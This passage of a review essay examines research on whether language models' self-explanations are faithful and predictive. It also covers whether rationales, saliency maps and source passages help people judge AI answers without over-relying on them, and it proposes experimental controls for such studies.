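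Hong and Roth think leaked answers alone can't easily explain the chain-of-thought result, which seems right. But a student that learns to reason about passages probably gets better at answering questions, and so agrees more often with any competent model. To show that the student learned something specific to Llama, they would need another student trained on Llama's answers with a different model's reasoning. Marking the top sentences brought no benefit once the student could read the whole text, which also fits the suspicion about the missing passage.

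### Newer models explaining themselves

The largest recent test is in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, published at a machine-learning conference in 2026. Mayne, Kang and colleagues wanted a measure that still works on the newest models, which seldom follow the planted hints used in older tests. They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of questions. Most of the questions asked for a yes-or-no prediction about a person, such as whether a patient has heart disease.

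They paired each record with a real one from the same dataset rather than an invented edit. The two records usually differed in one or two features. Two patients, for example, might differ in age and blood pressure. Five language models acted as observers. Their input always included the first question and the model's answer to it, so the explanation was the only addition.

Every model's explanations helped, with gains of 3.8 to 10.8 points, or 11% to 37% when normalized. The smallest model did worst, but beyond a modest size, larger models were not consistently better.

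They then replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The model's own explanation did better in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 points of normalized gain. For the GPT-5 family, the gain was 35.9% with the model's own explanations and 31.7% with the replacements. Across the families, the replacements retained 88% to 95% of the gain, close to the nine tenths in Hong and Roth's experiment, although the tasks were very different.

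The source of the useful information doesn't matter to someone who only wants to predict the model, but it matters for faithfulness, because only the small remaining advantage suggests that a model has information about itself that other models lack. Mayne and colleagues point out that even this advantage may not come from introspection, since a model could have learned about its own behavior during training. But models trained on similar data may often reach the same answer for the same reasons. Another model's explanation could then be true of this one too, so the shared nine tenths may still be faithful.

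Some explanations fail badly even though explanations improve predictions on average. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue straight ahead and kill four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it preferred not to take active measures. When the sexes were swapped, it chose to swerve into the four men. For the models with a reported figure, all five observers predicted wrongly in about 6% to 15% of cases even though they had the explanation. The paper calls these explanations highly misleading, but the observers might have got some of these cases wrong anyway. A better count would include only cases where observers predicted correctly without the explanation and wrongly with it.

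Results also varied by subject, from an average normalized gain of 43% on diabetes to 6% on moral dilemmas. On the dilemmas, Gemma-3-12B's explanations made observers worse at predicting the model, with a normalized gain of −30%. In a smaller test on BBQ, a set of questions about social stereotypes that is closer to ordinary question answering, the normalized gain was only 9.4% for Qwen3-32B and 2.9% for Gemma-3-27B, compared with about 35% for each on the main datasets. The higher gains therefore probably don't apply to question answering in general.

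For the Qwen models, short explanations addressed to the user helped more than the full reasoning traces, which were over five times as long. This doesn't really conflict with Hong and Roth's result, because the chains of thought in that study were only two or three dozen words long. An observer may find the relevant reason more easily in a short text.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* has no saliency condition, so it doesn't show whether rationales are better than saliency maps. Its records would suit that comparison well, because each feature could receive a saliency score and the observer already sees the whole record.

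### Observers that bring their own habits

An automated observer may predict a model's output well without the explanation. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, showed four open language models examples of a text classifier's predictions, with or without explanations, and asked them to predict its output for new texts. The explanations were saliency scores, written rationales, or descriptions of concepts found inside the classifier.

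With three of the four observers, the explanations produced only small gains. On several datasets, an observer that knew only the task and the class names correctly predicted the classifier's output more than 70% of the time. The classifier was wrong on half of the texts, so always giving the correct label would have scored 50%. To reach 70%, the observer also had to match at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes. Apparently, the same texts were difficult for both, and the observer made many of the same errors.

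Poché and colleagues suggest that the observers mostly solved the classification task themselves. On a set of long film reviews, the observers' predictions almost always matched the correct label, whatever the prompt contained. Explicitly telling them to simulate the classifier generally lowered their scores. Explanations helped most on emotions that are hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance, where solving the task directly was less reliable.

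One remedy is to rename the classes "Class_0", "Class_1" and so on, so that the observer has to learn what each means. But this rewards explanations that leak those meanings. If the explanation for a text in Class_0 contains the word "surgeon", the observer learns what Class_0 stands for and can go back to solving the task. Poché and colleagues tested a dummy explanation that just names the predicted class, and it beat every genuine concept-based method. A written rationale could easily leak the class too, by mentioning it in passing.

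This is a stronger objection to raw accuracy, such as Chen and colleagues' precision, than to simulatability gain. An observer's own ability to solve the task cancels out of the gain if it is the same with and without the explanation, though it leaves less room for improvement. The study also provides little evidence about how well models explain themselves, because a separate language model wrote the rationales for the classifier. Its observers had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason before answering, so stronger ones might make better use of explanations.

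Stronger observers can also gain less from explanations. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, explanations raised Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy from 79.4% to 84.2% and Qwen3-32B's from 65.0% to 76.9%. The difference remains after normalizing, with gains of 23% and 34%. Without explanations, Qwen3-32B expected a changed answer in 39% of the cases where the model's answer stayed the same. Explanations cut this to 20%, so part of their benefit came from correcting the observer's own bias.

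An earlier paper by Hong and Roth, *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), found that explanations can also reduce bias. Observers tended to repeat the model's original answer, but they did so less when given explanations, especially when that answer was wrong. Explanations helped both people and language models, though the size of the benefit depended on the observer and on how the new questions were constructed. The result for people is encouraging because most of the other recent evidence comes from automated observers. Explanations also made people more confident, which could be a problem when an explanation is misleading.

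### Controls for a sound test

A researcher who wants to compare rationales with saliency maps on questions like the one about the hike could combine the best features of these studies:

- Give the observer the full original question, any passage, the model's answer and the new question in every condition. Otherwise, an explanation may help just by quoting something the observer was missing.
- Keep the model's answers the same across conditions, since asking for a rationale can change them.
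- Choose new questions where the model sometimes changes its answer and sometimes doesn't, and include plenty of its mistakes. Also report the score of a rule that always predicts the same answer as before.
- Include dummy explanations. For a saliency map, highlight random words or sentences. For a rationale, use one that only restates the answer.
- Swap in another model's explanation of the same answer, and do the same with another model's saliency map. The difference estimates how much of the gain is specific to the model.
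- Match the length and format of the explanations, and try more than one wording of the saliency map. Naming one extra word nearly halved the gain for Llama in Hong and Roth's test.
- Ask the model each new question several times, because random variation limits how predictable it can be. For Qwen3-32B, Mayne and colleagues put the highest possible normalized gain at 78%.
- Use several automated observers and report each one separately, with its accuracy before and after. Test people on at least a sample, and have a control group make both rounds of predictions without explanations.

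## Testing whether an explanation helps people judge an answer

Most people who read an explanation want to know whether to believe the model's answer, and predicting its other answers is at best a step towards that. A user study can directly test whether explanations help by showing people a mix of right and wrong answers and recording which ones they accept. In such studies, written explanations have sometimes made people more accurate and sometimes led them to accept wrong answers, while saliency maps have not clearly helped more than simpler aids.

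### How to build the study

1. Choose questions with known answers and fix the share that the model gets wrong. Real mistakes are better than invented ones, which may be easier or harder to spot.
2. Assign each participant at random to one kind of support, such as the answer alone, the answer with the model's confidence, a rationale, a saliency map or a source passage. Have another group work without the model.
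3. Ask participants to accept or reject each answer, or to give their own final answer after seeing the model's.
4. Pay for correct decisions, so that people have a reason to check.
5. Report separately how often people accept the model's right answers and its wrong ones, and how long they take.

Over-reliance means accepting a wrong answer from the model. An explanation can increase over-reliance while appearing to make people and the model work better together. In an invented example, a model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right.

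| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (of 60) | 45 | 51 |
| Wrong answers accepted (of 40) | 12 | 20 |
| Agreement with the model | 57% | 71% |
| Correct decisions | 73% | 71% |

The explanation raises agreement by 14 percentage points but lowers accuracy by two. It raises acceptance of right answers by 10 points and of wrong answers by 20, so it would improve accuracy only if the model were right more than two thirds of the time. If the model were right 90% of the time, the same acceptance rates would raise accuracy from 74.5% to 81.5%, which is still below the 90% that someone would score by accepting every answer.

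Tests of explanations should compare people's scores with the model's own. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) reviewed earlier studies in which explanations had improved people's decisions, and found that the model alone would usually have done better than people did with explanations. In one study, people spotted fake hotel reviews 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with help, while the model scored 87.0%.

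### Saliency maps as an aid to decisions

Bansal and colleagues chose examples on which the model was about as accurate as people. Around 100 crowd workers per condition judged whether each of 50 reviews was positive. The model was right on 84% of the reviews. On beer reviews, people scored 82% alone, 89% when they saw the model's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw LIME highlights. Adding the highlights made no significant difference on beer or book reviews.

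On the beer reviews, highlighting the words behind the model's choice made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, highlights raised people's accuracy by about five points when the model was wrong, perhaps because most of its mistakes there were obvious to people. Bansal and colleagues also tried highlighting evidence for both labels when the model was unsure. This made people less likely to agree with its uncertain answers but did not make them more accurate overall.

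*Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2023) compared LIME explanations with example-based ones, which showed the two most similar cases from the model's training data with their correct labels and the model's predictions. The 26 participants, most of whom had experience with machine learning, judged either whether a person earned more than $50,000 or which of five professions a biography described. They first judged 16 cases alone, then saw the same cases with the model's predictions, half with LIME and half with similar examples. The model was wrong on six of the 16.

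LIME did not improve on people's unaided decisions, and it led to over-reliance. With similar examples, people relied less on wrong predictions and did better than either they or the model did alone. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, 2026) reports that in the income task, people did best with examples, next best without the model and worst with LIME. In the biography task, they did best with examples, next best with LIME and worst without the model.

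The study had only 13 people per task. Every prediction came with an explanation, so the study can't show whether LIME caused the over-reliance or whether people would have relied too much on the predictions alone. The comparison between LIME and examples is sounder. Examples have an advantage because readers learn something new about the task from the correct labels, while LIME only marks information they can already see. One participant complained that the highlights made them "think less".

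Kenny and colleagues also tested whether language models could replace human participants in studies like this. On the income task, all 14 models' rankings correlated positively with the human ranking. This is weak evidence for replacing people, because a random ranking of three conditions correlates positively half the time and the models probably make similar errors.

### Written explanations as an aid to decisions

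Bansal and colleagues tested written explanations on 20 logic questions from the LSAT, the law school entrance test. One of the researchers, not a model, wrote the explanations by condensing those in a preparation book to at most two sentences, and wrote arguments for the wrong options in the same style. The model answered 65% of the questions correctly. Seeing its answer and confidence raised people's accuracy by about a fifth compared with working alone. Adding an explanation made no significant difference overall, and explaining only the model's choice lowered accuracy when that choice was wrong.

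A newer study found a large benefit from model-written explanations. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 80 university students ten LSAT questions each, with answers from ChatGPT-5. They chose the questions so that six of the answers were right and four were wrong. Each row of the table is a separate group of 20 students, and "corrected" means the student chose the right option after seeing a wrong answer.

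| Shown with the model's answer | Right answers followed | Wrong answers corrected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| ChatGPT-5's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

Only the students who saw ChatGPT-5's explanations beat the 60% that the model scored alone. They scored 24 points higher than students who saw only the answer. About 16 of those points came from following right answers more often, and the other eight came from correcting wrong ones. The explanations apparently helped students tell right answers from wrong ones, whereas the explanation in the invented example above made people accept more of both.

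However, the improvement in correcting errors depends on just four questions. Cohen and colleagues also report an identical test statistic for accuracy and for error correction, so one of the two is probably a mistake. The study had no group without the model, so it doesn't show how much students gained compared with working alone.

The expert explanations, taken from Bansal and colleagues' study, again helped much less than one might expect. This may be because a researcher wrote persuasive arguments for the wrong options, while ChatGPT-5's explanations of its own mistakes may have contained gaps that students could notice. ChatGPT-5's explanations may also have been more detailed. Cohen and colleagues did not test either possibility.

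The same paper reports no such benefit for picture puzzles that ask people to find the missing panel of a pattern. The design was similar, with 100 students in five groups and a model that was right on six of ten puzzles. Students scored 24.6% alone and between 53.5% and 60.5% with the model's answer. They scored highest when they also saw the probability of each option, but adding probabilities, written explanations or occlusion heatmaps was not significantly better than showing the answer alone. Students corrected 16.2% of the model's wrong answers when they had a written explanation and 37.5% when they had probabilities, a difference that could be due to chance.

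This experiment included both a real saliency map and a model's written explanations, which studies of people's decisions rarely do. But the written explanations came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the heatmaps from a specialised image network, so even a clear difference would have been hard to attribute to the type of explanation. In a smaller experiment with 27 students, showing an explanation after the answer left accuracy almost unchanged, at 48.8% compared with 49.8%, but raised the students' confidence from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5.

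### Rationales as a source of knowledge

In *Are Machine Rationales (Not) Useful to Humans?*, Joshi, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested whether a rationale helps people answer a question themselves. Crowd workers answered a question from StrategyQA or OpenBookQA, read a rationale from GPT-3 or one of two T5 models, and answered again. Five people answered each question, and the majority decided the result. A rationale counted as useful if it turned a wrong answer into a right one.

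| Answer before → after the rationale | StrategyQA | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong → right (useful) | 17.8% | 15.3% |
| Either → wrong (not useful) | 35.0% | 54.9% |
| Right → right (unsure) | 47.2% | 29.9% |

The "not useful" group combines people the rationale misled with people who were wrong from the start, so the table doesn't show whether rationales helped on balance. On StrategyQA, people were right 65% of the time after reading the rationales, but their accuracy beforehand could have been from 47% to 82%.

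T5-Large, which had trained on the full dataset, was the most accurate of the three models on StrategyQA, with 67.0% of questions right, but 44.1% of its rationales were not useful. GPT-3 got only 60.0% right, and 25.8% of its rationales were not useful. Across all the rationales, whether the model had answered correctly was almost unrelated to whether its rationale helped. These are old models and the percentages are probably out of date, but the study shows why a model's accuracy is a poor substitute for testing its rationales on people.

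Joshi and colleagues left out CommonsenseQA because people were already better at it than the models. Someone reading the hike question can judge "backpack" without help, so a study of human decisions needs harder questions.

### Source passages

In open-domain question answering, a system searches a large collection of documents for an answer, and the passage it finds can serve as an explanation. *Human Evaluation of Spoken vs. Visual Explanations for Open-Domain QA* (González, Bansal and colleagues, 2020) tested whether such explanations help people judge answers, using questions that people had typed into Google. Each crowd worker accepted or rejected 40 answers, half of them wrong. Workers earned 15 cents for accepting a right answer and lost 15 cents for accepting a wrong one, while rejecting an answer had no effect on pay. The table shows how often the 75 workers in each condition decided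 correctly.

| Added to the answer | Spoken | On screen |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 57.2% | – |
| Confidence | 68.1% | – |
| Confidence and the sentence containing the answer | 75.6% | 74.7% |
| Confidence and the whole passage | 70.4% | 77.6% |
| Confidence and a summary written by a person | 71.3% | – |

Showing the passage or sentence on screen also reduced over-reliance. People accepted 40% of wrong answers when they heard only the answer and the model's confidence, compared with 30% when they could read the passage and 32% when they could read the sentence. Part of that difference may come from reading instead of listening, because nobody saw the confidence score alone on screen. González and colleagues also removed questions where the model was right but the passage didn't justify its answer, which favours passages.

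Passages still misled people. When asked how many teams play in baseball's National League, the system answered 30 and quoted a sentence that gave 30 as the total for the National League and American League, with 15 in each. Many people accepted the answer. More often, in 60% to 65% of the errors, the text was plausible but did not answer the question.

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) directly compared passages with model-written explanations. They had 162 people check answers that an AI system had extracted from three science articles, such as a study's location or main finding. On average, 30% of the answers were deliberate errors. One group had the full article, another had the three paragraphs that best matched the answer's words, and the third had only an explanation from a language model. The last two columns below are calculated from the overall accuracy and acceptance rates.

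| Support | Seconds per correct judgement | Correct decisions | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 85.7% | 91% | 26% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 | 83.1% | 84% | 19% |
| Model's explanation | 25.4 | 80.8% | 98% | 60% |

Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, so reporting only that figure would have missed the main result. People given the explanation were fastest but accepted about three fifths of the wrong answers. People given paragraphs saved time without accepting more wrong answers, though they rejected more right ones.

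The design probably exaggerates the danger of explanations. Irons and colleagues told participants that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct, but their prompt asked the model to justify the answer, though it sometimes objected to a wrong one anyway. Participants who trusted the explanation as a check were therefore often reading a one-sided argument, and they could not open the article. A fairer test would ask the model whether the answer was correct, or tell participants that it had been asked to justify the answer.

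Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) reported a similar result earlier in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*. In their experiment, 80 crowd workers checked factual claims using search results, explanations from a language model, or both. They were faster with explanations than with search results, and about as accurate, but they relied too much on explanations that were wrong. Having both was no better than having search results alone.

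An explanation does less harm when people read the sources. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people eight claims to check. Each claim came with an AI verdict and two evidence documents they could click to open, and the verdict was wrong for half the claims. People could use the verdict or do more research.

| Explanation | Right verdicts used | Wrong verdicts used |
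|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8% | 35.5% |
| Reasons for the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% |
| Reasons for the model's uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% |

The differences between explanations were not significant. About two thirds of participants opened both documents for every claim, whereas Warren and colleagues cite studies in which only 10% to 28% of people clicked links to outside sources. But explanations reduced the share of people who opened all the documents, from 83% without one to between 55% and 57% with one. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) also supports offering sources. It found that explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, while clickable sources increased reliance on right answers and reduced it on wrong ones.

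### Why a source passage is not a saliency map

In question answering, a passage often takes the place of a saliency map because both point to text that seems to support the answer. But a search usually selects passages for their similarity to the question or answer, not for their effect on the model's output. Irons and colleagues chose their paragraphs by word overlap after the answer existed. González and colleagues' system did take its answer from the displayed passage, but they did not test which words determined the answer.

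A passage can therefore help readers spot an error even if it had no influence on the model, and a perfectly faithful saliency map can leave the error hidden. If the words "a total of 30 teams" led the baseball system to answer 30, a faithful map would highlight the phrase that misled readers. It might not highlight the correct number, which is at the end of the same sentence.

González and colleagues suggest that passages helped because they gave people new knowledge, while highlights in a review mark text already on the screen. Highlighting within a passage may add a little. *QED* (2020) had raters judge 50 right and 50 wrong answers, some with highlights linking the question to the passage. González and colleagues call the improvement from these highlights marginal, and people had made them by hand. The success of passages is therefore evidence for showing sources, but it is little evidence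 for or against saliency maps.

### When explanations help

These studies probably disagree largely because some readers could check the explanation and others couldn't. An LSAT question contains everything needed to test an argument about it, so a student can look for the flaw. Someone who sees an explanation of an article without the article itself has to take the explanation's claims on trust. In the picture puzzles, readers had to translate a verbal explanation back into shapes and positions, which may have made it hard to check. Checkable explanations don't always help, though, since Bansal and colleagues' LSAT explanations were checkable too.

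The share of wrong answers also affects the result. It ranged from 16% to 50% in the decision studies above. Such high shares are useful for measuring over-reliance but often unrealistic. Cohen and colleagues, for example, looked for relatively hard LSAT questions and checked ChatGPT-5's answers to them before choosing the final ten. If only 5% of the answers in Irons and colleagues' study had been wrong, and people had accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as in the actual study, the group with explanations would have decided correctly about 95% of the time and the group with the full article about 90%. But the group with explanations would still have accepted more than twice as many wrong answers. Which group did better depends on how serious a missed error is. People may also check less when errors are rare, but these experiments can't show whether they do.

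Longer answers are harder to check. In Irons and colleagues' study, the type of support made no significant difference to accuracy on short answers such as a location. On lists and summaries, people with the full article were more accurate than people with the model's explanation, and probably slightly more accurate than people with three paragraphs. A short explanation or a few passages can leave out the detail that shows part of a long answer is wrong.

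More detailed evidence doesn't necessarily make people more careful. In *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026), 26 researchers edited AI-written text about scientific papers. One interface gave ordinary citations, and the other matched each claim to evidence and marked claims without support. Participants trusted the AI less with the detailed interface but relied on its text just as much, apparently because checking and rewriting it took too much effort. Measuring only trust would have wrongly suggested that the detailed interface made them more careful.
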